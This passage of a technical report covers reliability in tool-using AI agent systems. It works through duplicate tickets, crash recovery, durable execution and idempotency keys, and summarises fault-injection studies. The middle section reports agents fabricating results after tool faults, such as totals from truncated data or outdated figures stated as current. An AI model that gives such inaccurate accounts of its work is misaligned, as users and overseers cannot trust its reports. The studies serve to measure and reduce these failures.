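| 7 | The ticketing system creates ticket 4813, and the application saves the result | 4812 and 4813 | 4813 |
| 8 | The drafting agent quotes 4813, the reviewer approves, and the reply passes the Guard | 4812 and 4813 | 4813 |

As in the earlier example of a lost response, every output was valid and the agents spoke in the correct order. The model made no mistake either, because opening a ticket is the right response to a new complaint and the restored history contained no sign of an old one. A more capable model would have had the same history to work from.

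For a rough estimate of how often this might happen, suppose each complaint takes 30 seconds, including 3 seconds between creating the ticket and the next save. If one run in 1,000 crashes at a random moment, the chance of a duplicate ticket is 0.001 × 3/30, or 1 in 10,000. A shop that handled 5,000 complaints a day and restarted every crashed run would create a duplicate about every two days. The shop could test the system on a few hundred complaints without seeing a duplicate.

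Faster saves would make duplicate tickets rarer but could not eliminate them, because the ticket and the saved state are in different systems and the process can crash between the two updates. If the application instead recorded the ticket as open before making the request, a crash between those steps would leave a record of a ticket that did not exist. The restarted agent would then skip the request, and the lamp would have no ticket.

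### Why a caller cannot tell a lost request from a lost reply

The same uncertainty arises without a crash when the connection to the ticketing system fails. Suppose `open_ticket` sends its request, waits 30 seconds and receives nothing. The request or the reply may have been lost, or the request may still be in a queue and produce a ticket a minute later.

In all three cases the caller has the same information, which is that it sent a request and received no reply, so any rule that uses only this information must prescribe the same action in each case. The table shows how many tickets result if the code retries once without further faults and if it gives up.

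| Response to silence | Request lost | Reply lost | Request delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither rule produces exactly one ticket every time. A longer timeout helps with slow requests, but not with lost ones. Even when giving up leaves one ticket, the agent has no ticket number to give the customer.

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark explained the general principle in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper about where to put functions such as error checking in a computer network. Their main example is copying a file between two computers. Even if the network delivers every piece correctly, a disk error or a bug in the copying program can still damage the file. A complete check has to compare the stored copy with the original, and only the applications at the two ends can do this, however reliable the network is.

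The paper applies the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, could confirm that it had delivered a message to the destination computer, but not that the computer had acted on it, which is what senders usually want to know. Similarly, a network can remove duplicates it created itself, but when an application times out and resends a request, the network treats the two requests as different messages and delivers both.

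Only the ticketing system determines whether a ticket exists, not Guardrails, AutoGen or the network. When the model requests `open_ticket` again, that request is a new and valid tool call.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark accepted reliability in the lower layers as a way to improve performance, because an application that rarely has to recover runs faster. Guardrails' retries help in this way by handling many brief failures at the model provider, which leaves fewer for the application, but they cannot establish whether the whole task succeeded.

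The shop's code cannot resolve the uncertainty on its own. It could search the ticketing system for an existing ticket before retrying, but a delayed request might still arrive just after the search. If the ticketing system can recognise repeats by an identifier, called an idempotency key, a better method is to attach the same key to every attempt for one complaint.

### Which faults each tool handles

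The table covers the libraries' own behaviour, without extra recovery code from the developer. The "Records" column lists what remains available after the fault.

| Fault | Tool | Detects | Retries | Records | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call times out | Guardrails | Yes | Yes, with backoff | The error, if retries fail | Yes, if a retry succeeds |
| Model call times out | AutoGen | Yes | Only if the library that connects to the model does | The error and traceback, if the run ends | Only through such a retry |
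| Tool raises an error | Guardrails | No | No | Nothing | No |
| Tool raises an error | AutoGen | Yes | Only if the model requests the tool again | Error text in the agent's history | Sometimes, through a corrected request |
| Tool's reply gets lost | Guardrails | No | No | Nothing | No |
| Tool's reply gets lost | AutoGen | Only if the tool's code raises a timeout | Only if the model requests the tool again, which may duplicate the side effect | The request, but not its outcome | No |
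| Agent fails in a group chat | Guardrails | No | No | Nothing | No |
| Agent fails in a group chat | AutoGen | Yes | No | A `RuntimeError` with the original error as text | No |
| Process crashes | Guardrails | No | No | Only what the application has copied from the Guard's history | No |
| Process crashes | AutoGen | No | No | The last state that the application wrote to disk | No |

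## What agents do when their tools fail: fault-injection experiments

When `open_ticket` fails, AutoGen often passes the error to the model as text. What happens next depends largely on the model, which may try again, use another tool, report the failure or invent a ticket number. Researchers use fault injection to measure how often agents do each of these, causing chosen faults and recording how the agent responds.

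One large study used AutoGen, and the others used different frameworks or custom agents. None tested the Guardrails library, so the evidence about it is indirect.

### How fault injection works

Real failures are too rare and too varied to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them with an interceptor, a piece of code placed between the agent and its tools. According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), an injected fault has three settings: the boundary where it occurs, the condition that triggers it and the operation that the interceptor performs. For the shop, these might be the connection to the ticketing system, the first call to `open_ticket` and the deletion of the response. The researchers compare the result with a run in which the interceptor changes nothing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the approach to chaos engineering at Netflix, where engineers deliberately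 caused failures in their own production systems.

Four choices largely determine what an experiment can show.

| Choice | Example in the shop | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault | An error message, or another customer's ticket number | An error is visible, but the agent has to work out that a normal-looking number is wrong |
| Persistence | A one-second overload, or a revoked password | Retrying gets past an overload but not a revoked password |
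| Other routes | A second way to open a ticket, or none | With no other route, the agent can at best report a permanent failure |
| Test of success | The agent's statement that a ticket is open, or the ticketing system's own records | An agent may announce a ticket that does not exist |

The interceptor itself can also affect the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a design in which each call has a 20% chance of a fault by default. After a fault, the interceptor's code retries the call up to three times, with preset success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so the agent receives an error in only about 2% of calls. The interceptor recovers from the other faults without any action by the agent.

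Some experiments remove the model's behaviour from the comparison. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) sets the model's proposed actions in advance to study the software that carries them out. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery policies under identical faults.

### Wrong data and visible errors

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes RetryRealistic, a testbed in which agents work with real files, databases and a command line inside an isolated folder. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool fails. The testbed injects nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, denied permissions and truncated results. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of all retries, while the other faults persist.

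Four models produced 2,100 runs, each with a planned fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
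| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

In one case labeled a fabrication, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, because the agent correctly summed the rows it had but treated them as the whole table.

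Truncated results led to fabrications in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate for any fault. The true risk is probably higher, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the result had only one row. Denied permissions were harder to overcome. Only 6.6% of answers were correct, but 78.1% of runs with this fault ended in an honest failure.

To test whether the content of the tool's response caused this difference, the researchers changed only that content. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. Agents seldom questioned the bad data. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once, a pattern the researchers call silent ingestion.

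The shop could run into the same problem when its agent searches for existing tickets. If the search returns half the list and leaves out ticket 4812, the agent may conclude that the lamp has no ticket and open a duplicate.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found an even larger gap between visible and hidden faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools. Each task has one version without faults and four with faults, for 2,000 versions in all. The researchers tested nine models, with and without a prompt that warned that tools might fail and listed ways to recover. Without faults or the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3%. The table shows their success rates with faults.

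| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With a warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that clears on a retry | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Permanent error | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data that clears on a retry | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Permanently wrong data | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

The warning helped most with wrong data, so part of the problem is that models do not look for it unless prompted. Even with the warning, both models did far worse with wrong data than without faults. The warning also prompted them to expect a problem, and an agent always prompted this way might waste many calls on tools that work.

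*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of every 10 scenarios with a tool error, but only between 4.2 and 5.2 with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. In one scenario, the user asks for the latest population of India and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The tool's response includes the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and describe the results as a hypothesis.

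### When no other route exists

In ToolMaze, agents recovered most often when a task offered simple substitutes for the failed tool. They recovered less often when there was no substitute or when several steps each had alternatives to combine.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on real incidents. They collected 57,240 discussions about 1,774 open-source tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model sorted the reported failures by type and persistence. In the resulting mix, 91.3% of faults were permanent and 71.2% were explicit errors. Users are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that vanishes, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often tools fail.

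The experiments used 25 tasks, two models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B), and three agent frameworks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions: no interceptor, an inactive interceptor, and an interceptor that injected faults. This gave 1,350 runs, 450 per condition. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 with the inactive interceptor to 3.23 with the fault-injecting one.

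This 60% drop is weaker evidence about recovery than it seems. Once the interceptor selected a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to any tool. An agent facing permanent errors therefore had no working tool to switch to and could at best report the problem.

The scoring did not reward agents for reporting that a tool had failed. A language model graded the answers, and it gave zero to an agent that said it could not use a map search and offered to try something else. Another agent worked out unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues point out this flaw and also report a stricter score, which excludes answers without tool evidence. That score fell by 63%.

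### Advice after a failure

Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, checked what the agents had done instead of relying on what they said. The agents ran on two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, and worked in a private installation of GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking issues. Each agent had to read some files, look at the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report. This resembles the shop's task of opening one ticket, but Gupta's software prevented duplicate writes, so the experiment does not show how often agents would otherwise create them.

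The main experiment tested whether advice helps an agent that is about to stop too early. One group received a list of unfinished steps with instructions, another received a neutral message to take one more turn, and a third received older advice. Gupta planned 1,944 runs across three models, nine tasks and six conditions. The conditions included short rate limits, a burst of server errors, a forged verification result and a revoked permission.

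The table compares matched runs with the new advice and the neutral message.

| Model | Pairs with known results | Only advice succeeded | Only neutral message succeeded | Effect of advice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 |

The last two results are inconclusive because some of the 216 pairs planned for each model are missing, and those pairs could make the effect either positive or negative. For GPT-4.1, the effect could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points.

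All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. Each time, the agent reported the work incomplete and made no further tool calls, although it still had six tools available. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete," but Gupta cannot tell whether this sentence or another part of the message was responsible. In a separate experiment with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, advice lowered success by 7.91 points, with 17 losses and no wins.

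Gupta then revised the advice to include more information about what the software had already done. On six further tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with the new advice, compared with 142 of 192 with a neutral message. Part of the gain came from cases in which GitLab had created an issue but the agent never received the response. The software that ran the agent's calls had received that response, so the advice could include what had happened. In the shop's lost-reply case, the response never reaches the shop's software, so no advice could include the ticket number.

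A simple retry in ordinary code solved much of the rate-limit problem. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 21 of 48 rate-limited runs. One automatic retry raised this to 46, and so did a neutral message. When the fault was a forged verification result, the retry rule did not apply, and the model succeeded in only 3 of 24 runs, while the neutral message raised this to 23. Mazumder and Lia found a similar difference between faults. Retries raised their weakest agent's success with timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but its success with stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever they tried.

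Gupta's results also depended on whether the check covered only the final state or the whole procedure. With no fault injected, GPT-4.1 created the correct issue and report in all 32 neutral runs with known results. It met the full requirements in only 17 of them. In the other 15, it skipped required reading or verification and gave no valid final response. A team that cares only about having exactly one ticket would count all 32 as successes.

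These experiments cover a narrow range of tasks, and Gupta has not released the code or the complete records. They are still good evidence that sensible-looking recovery advice may not help.

### Faults between agents

A team of agents has more places where a fault can occur than a single agent does. MAST, the list of failure modes by Cemri and colleagues, describes failures that arose on their own. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems (MetaGPT, Table-Critic and Camel), running each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. To score robustness, they took the tasks a system solved without a fault and measured the share it still solved with one.

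Repeated and misdirected messages did little harm. MetaGPT kept a score above 93% because its ordinary code filters out duplicates and loops. Parsers and automatic retries handled most malformed tool calls. Invented facts were much harder to handle because they look like any other text. Inserting them into MetaGPT's messages cut its score to 45.3% with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3.

Unworkable plans lowered MetaGPT's score to 55.9% with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic, in which one agent reviews another's work and can send it back, stayed above 89%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the review loop. But MetaGPT was writing programs and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the difference may come partly from the tasks.

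### An experiment on AutoGen

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested AutoGen directly, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks in areas such as online shopping, website administration and programming. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. An interceptor delayed, dropped or corrupted messages between agents, or made them incomplete or out of date.

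The researchers arranged the agents in three ways. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence and a final agent decides. The flat arrangement adds a direct connection from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor instructs the worker and judges the evidence itself.

In the main set of runs, 15,882 faults took effect, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2% for incomplete messages. In one example, a message arrived in a valid format but without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing, so the failure rates partly reflect this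 strict standard.

The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. This gap is largely due to the design, because the extra connection carried a copy of the evidence from before the interceptor altered it, so the deciding agent could still get the original. The result shows the value of a second, undamaged path, but it doesn't show that flat teams are sixteen times as reliable in general.

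AutoGen's group chats publish each response to every agent, which may give some of the same protection when one agent fails to receive a message. This would not help when a tool returns half a table, because all the agents would receive the same half.

A team could also recover when it had another chance to get the missing information. In 110 website administration runs with DeepSeek, the interceptor removed a tool result while the worker was still using its tools. The worker later obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

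Zhou and colleagues interfered only with the content and delivery of messages. Their experiment does not test how AutoGen handles exceptions, cancelled runs or saved states, so the evidence on those comes from AutoGen's code and documentation.

### Whether stronger models remove the problem

The studies disagree about the value of a stronger model, partly because they measured different things. Iannillo and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than gpt-oss-20B, though the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either model. Their title says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", but the experiment is a weak test of this. The two models scored almost the same without faults, 8.37 for the larger and 8.13 for the smaller, so they differed in size but not clearly in ability. Even an excellent model can also do little when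 every tool has failed permanently.

Zhu and colleagues offer better evidence that model size helps agents recover from faults less than it helps them do ordinary work. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in the share of tasks completed when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points in the share of faults overcome. The sample is small, and the models come from four developers and differ in much more than size.

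The newest models in these experiments handled visible faults well. In Gupta's later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known result, even with only automatic recovery and no advice. Those tasks had exact instructions, though, and the software already handled retries and duplicates. Most of the models tested on hidden faults are older, so current models may handle those faults better.

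Recovering well and failing honestly are separate abilities. In RetryRealistic, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that a developer comparing only their success rates would miss.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning that their agents produce before acting, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers barely changed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families in 1,920 trials. The reasoning models noticed faults less often and took more actions, with no net gain in recovery. Both findings can be true, because removing the reasoning from one agent is a different change from replacing it with a separately trained model.

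A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one if its instructions are wrong. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's reviewing agent to trust another agent without checking, then inserted errors into that agent's work. The system scored 70.6% for robustness with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more faithfully. Developers usually want models to follow instructions, so this result is mainly a warning about the instructions given to reviewers.

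### What a schema check or a second agent would catch

Guardrails and a reviewing agent could each catch some of the failures in these experiments. The table gives the likely result for a Guard that checks tool results and final answers, and for a second agent that reads the same conversation as the first.

| Failure | Guard | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result has the wrong format | Yes, with a schema | Probably |
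| A required field is missing | Yes, with a schema | Not reliably |
| A value is out of date but has a date attached | Yes, if a validator compares the date | Sometimes |
| The answer contains a number that no tool returned | Not with a schema, but a custom validator could compare the two | Often, if it sees the tool results |
| A list is missing half its rows | Only if something gives the expected number of rows | Rarely |
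| A ticket number has the right format but belongs to another customer | Only if a validator looks it up | Only if it looks it up |

A schema would help with the incomplete messages in the AutoGen experiment. The verifier, a language model, accepted a message with three missing fields. Ordinary code could have rejected it with very little computation.

To catch an invented number, a system must compare the answer with the tool results. Kaynar and colleagues tested this with a Monitor that combines a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. The code checks whether the answer's main values appear in the tool results and recalculates simple totals. If something does not match, the agent can revise its answer. A developer could write a similar validator in Guardrails.

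The full Monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version that relied on the model's assessment of the final answer was much less useful. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

With truncated data, even the final version reduced fabrications only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The second model starts monitoring after an error appears, and a truncated result contains no error. The code didn't help either, because the sum of half a table matches the half that the agent received. Telling the agents never to make up a value reduced fabrications when errors were visible, but not when data was truncated.

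Results for reviewing agents vary with the kind of mistake. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of errors. The researchers had put those errors into the agents' own responses, where an inspector may be able to find a mistake by redoing the work, but it cannot do this for a row of data that no agent has received. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors within multi-agent runs, agents corrected 20.3% of the errors themselves, an orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and another agent repaired only 1.4%.

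The most practical remedy for incomplete lists is to change the tool. If the ticketing system returned the total number of matching tickets along with the list, a validator could compare that total with the number of tickets received and, if they differed, stop the agent before it opened another ticket.

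## Saving progress, and repeating or undoing actions safely

In the earlier crash example, the shop ended up with tickets 4812 and 4813 for one lamp because it lost the first ticket's number. Saving progress more often makes such a loss less likely. The ticketing system can avoid acting on a repeated request only if it has a way to detect one, usually a key that the shop sends with each request. If a duplicate still gets through, the shop can try to undo it, but some actions cannot be undone.

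### Checkpoints in Microsoft Agent Framework

An AutoGen application has to call `save_state` and store the result itself, but Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, can save a workflow's progress automatically. A workflow consists of executors, which are steps such as an agent or a Python function, and connections that carry messages between them. It runs in rounds called supersteps. In each superstep, every executor with a waiting message runs, and the next superstep begins when they have all finished.

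According to Microsoft, Agent Framework creates a checkpoint at the end of each superstep. The checkpoint contains the executors' state, any state they share, pending requests (such as one for a person's approval), and the messages waiting for the next superstep. AutoGen's saved state would omit those messages.

Checkpointing works only if the developer provides storage for the checkpoints. In Python, the options are the process's memory, a local folder and Azure Cosmos DB, a cloud database that Microsoft recommends for production. Checkpoints in memory are lost if the process crashes. A custom executor must also save and restore its own data, as a custom agent does in AutoGen. When loading from a folder or database, Agent Framework rejects unfamiliar Python types unless the developer has listed them, so developers should test both saving and loading.

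Suppose the shop's workflow opens a ticket in one superstep, drafts the reply in the next and sends it in a third. If the process crashes during drafting, a new process loads the checkpoint with ticket number 4812 and drafts the reply again. If the process crashes after the ticketing system creates 4812 but before the superstep ends, the new process starts from the previous checkpoint and opens a second ticket, 4813. A resumed workflow is guaranteed not to repeat completed supersteps, as long as the storage survives and every executor saves its state, but it may rerun anything in the interrupted superstep.

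Running steps in parallel makes duplicate tickets more likely, because Agent Framework does not save the ticket number until the slowest executor in the superstep finishes. In the earlier estimate, a 3-second gap between creating the ticket and saving its number led to a duplicate about every two days. If a slow search runs alongside `open_ticket` and stretches that gap to 20 seconds of the 30-second run, the chance of a duplicate rises to 0.001 × 20/30, or 1 in 1,500. At 5,000 complaints a day, that would be more than three duplicates a day.

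### Where Genkit saves progress

Genkit, an open-source agent framework from Google, saves progress by tool round, which is one set of tool requests from the model and their results. Genkit's *Agent error handling* explains that in the JavaScript and Go versions, a failed run keeps every completed round. If the shop's agent opens ticket 4812 and the next model call fails, a retry continues with that ticket number instead of opening another ticket.

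A tool error can cause a duplicate even without a crash. When one tool in a round returns an error, Genkit's Go version discards the whole round, including the results of tools that succeeded, because a conversation cannot end on an unanswered tool request. If the model requests `open_ticket` and an order lookup together and the lookup fails, the ticket exists but the conversation no longer includes its number. The Python version goes back further, to the last completed turn, so a retry may repeat every tool call the agent made while answering the customer's latest message.

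*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems with side effects in every one. AutoGen users, for example, had reported that the first agent in a `GraphFlow` team ran twice. None of the frameworks ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once.

### Durable execution and replay

Durable execution saves the result of each step as soon as the step finishes, in storage outside the process. The developer writes the task as ordinary code, called an orchestration, which calls the steps in order. For the cracked lamp, the recorded steps might be:

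1. A model call that returns a request for `open_ticket`, with an address and a summary.
2. A tool call that returns "4812".
3. A model call that returns a draft reply.
4. A tool call that sends the reply.

If the process crashes during step 3, another process runs the orchestration again from the top. When the code reaches step 1, the durable-execution software returns the recorded request without calling the model. At step 2 it returns "4812" without contacting the ticketing system. The code then reaches step 3 with the same variable values as before the crash and continues, a technique developers call replay.

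Replay requires the orchestration to be deterministic, Microsoft's term for taking the same path each time. Checking the clock, drawing a random number or calling a language model again can break this rule. If the model ran again during replay, it might try to look up the customer's order before opening a ticket, but the next recorded result, "4812", would belong to a different step. Zheng and colleagues point out that even if the model is set to always pick its most likely token, small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. The software therefore has to treat each model call as a step and reuse its recorded output, which also saves the cost of a second call.

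Some agent frameworks can add durable execution without a rewrite. In November 2026, Microsoft announced an add-on for Pydantic AI, an agent framework from the developers of the Pydantic library. By default, the add-on turns the framework's model requests and tool calls into recorded steps. The announcement, Dresher's *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* (2026), warns that a step can run again if a crash interrupts it before its result is recorded, and that the add-on does not guarantee that side effects happen exactly once.

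The shop's crash happens in this gap. If the process dies after the ticketing system creates ticket 4812 but before the software records the result, replay reaches step 2, finds no recorded result and calls `open_ticket` again. As long as the storage survives and the orchestration is deterministic, a step with a recorded result never runs again, and any other step runs at least once if the task resumes and reaches it.

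The gap is much shorter than with checkpoints. If recording a result takes 50 milliseconds, the chance of a duplicate from a crash falls to 0.001 × 0.05/30, or 1 in 600,000. For the shop, that is one duplicate every four months. A lost reply can still cause duplicates, because the software has no result to record.

### Microsoft's Durable Task extension

AutoGen's successor offers durable execution through the Durable Task extension, which is packaged separately from the main framework. Microsoft announced the extension's general availability for .NET and Python on 9 November 2026. With it, an agent's conversation can continue on another machine after a restart, and a workflow can resume without repeating steps whose results were saved. A workflow can also wait days for an approval without keeping a process running. Developers can run the extension on Azure Functions, Microsoft's service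 for running code on demand, or on their own servers.

Dresher (2026) explains the design in *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* using nearly the same problem as the shop's lost reply. The chat history contains the user's request but does not show whether the work finished. The extension therefore stores proof that a request completed separately from the conversation.

Keeping the record of completed requests separate from the conversation history matters because conversations grow, and the extension may trim old messages to stay within a storage limit. The developer may also keep the history with another provider. If a chat message were the only sign that a request had finished, trimming it would make the request look unfinished. With a separate record, the extension can recognise a retry of a completed request and avoid running the agent again, even after the messages are gone.

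This record covers completed turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one request. Dresher acknowledges that if something fails after a tool creates the ticket but before the extension saves the turn as complete, the tool "still needs its own idempotency check" to prevent a duplicate. The tool's developer, not the extension, therefore has to handle the shop's original crash.

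In *Durable Task in the Real World* (2026), Dresher divides the responsibilities in five example applications between Durable Task and the application itself. For payments, Durable Task supplies the timers, callbacks and recovery policy, while the application keeps the payment ledger and deals with uncertain charges. For an agent that investigates incidents, Durable Task handles the approval and recovery steps, while the application has to make the tools safe to run. Dresher adds that a database, a queue and some scheduled jobs are sometimes the better choice. For the lamp, a small table of complaints and ticket numbers might be enough.

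### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if requesting it several times has the same effect as requesting it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is naturally idempotent, but creating a ticket is not. To make it idempotent, the caller attaches a unique value, called an idempotency key, to the request, and the receiving system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of creating another ticket.

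The shop's tool might build the key from the identifier that the mail system gave the customer's email:

```python
def open_ticket(complaint_id: str, address: str, summary: str) -> str:
    key = f"open-ticket:{complaint_id}"
    return ticketing_system.create(address, summary, idempotency_key=key)
```

The application should fill in `complaint_id` itself so that the model cannot miscopy it. After the crash, the new process sends the same key, and the ticketing system returns the existing ticket's number, 4812, instead of creating a second ticket.

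The ticketing system has to store the key, because a record in the shop's own database cannot stop the ticketing system from creating a second ticket. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that the ticketing system must do this atomically, saving both the key and the ticket or neither. If it created the ticket first and crashed before storing the key, a retry would create a duplicate.

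Choosing a good key takes some thought.

| Source of the key | Effect when the shop retries | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for each attempt | New key, so a second ticket | Gives no protection |
| The model's summary of the complaint | Same key only if the wording is identical | A reworded summary creates a second ticket |
| The customer's address | Same key | A new complaint from the same customer returns the old ticket |
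| The email's identifier | Same key | An email about two separate problems needs a key for each |

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which software computes the key from input fields specified for each tool. A repeated call within 24 hours returns the first result, which the paper says is mainly meant to prevent duplicate tickets. The developer still has to choose sensible fields, and a retry after 24 hours would create a new ticket. If a task can wait over a weekend for approval, the receiver has to keep the keys for at least that long.

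### When a restarted model rewords its request

Keys don't prevent duplicate actions if the model creates a new key after a restart. Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of this with Claude Code, a coding agent, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agent sent transfers to a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. In ten trials, the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from before a completed transfer. The agent made a second transfer in all ten, because it generated a new reference number and the bank treated the transfer as a new request. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

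Even with a stable key, a retry can fail if the model rewords the request. The payment company Stripe returns the original result when a request has the same key and parameters as an earlier one, but returns an error when the key is the same and the parameters differ. If the ticketing system followed the same rule, a restarted model that changed "lamp cracked" to "cracked desk lamp" would get an error instead of ticket 4812. This is safer than creating a duplicate ticket, but the agent still lacks the ticket number.

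Durable execution helps here because it reuses the recorded model output, so the summary stays the same. If the crash happens before the software records that output, rewording does no harm, because no tool has run yet. For agents that restart from checkpoints, Zheng and colleagues suggest logging each irreversible call and having a second model judge whether a new call means the same thing as a logged one. They had not built this system, and the second model could misjudge.

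The table shows how many tickets exist under each of three arrangements after the shop restarts a crashed run. These counts apply when the ticket agent shares a superstep with a slower step.

| Moment of the crash | Checkpoints | Durable execution | Durable execution with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves the shop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the ticket exists, before any record of its number | 2 | 2 | 1 |
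| After the number arrives, while the slower step is running | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After the superstep ends | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a key, repeated requests create at most one ticket. Durable execution makes the shop keep trying after a crash, with the same key and inputs. Together they guarantee exactly one ticket if the ticketing system honours keys, stores them long enough and eventually responds. After a crash, the shop may end up with no ticket if it doesn't retry, or two if it retries without a key.

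*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier systems for durable execution and similarly concludes that each guarantee either excludes outside calls or depends on an explicit mechanism to cover their effects, such as a completion record that the receiver saves together with the change.

### Whether agents use keys

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents duplicate actions and whether keys prevent it. The benchmark has six simulated services, including billing, tickets and email, and 12 fault settings. Across 25,930 runs with nine models, a separate ledger recorded what happened, so the results do not depend on the agents' own reports.

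When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the agents sent the request again, and both took effect in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. The agent had no reason to suspect a problem because it received a normal success message.

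A proof in the same paper shows why better checking cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* when its request is lost must resend the request by time *T*. Suppose the request was only delayed and takes effect after *T* + λ, where λ is how long a new ticket takes to appear in a search. Up to time *T*, the agent can't distinguish this case from a lost request, so it resends the request and creates two tickets.

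Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking reached the right result in 99% of runs. The next table shows results for delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. Time is simulated, and a run succeeded only if every required action happened exactly once.

| Policy | Success | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
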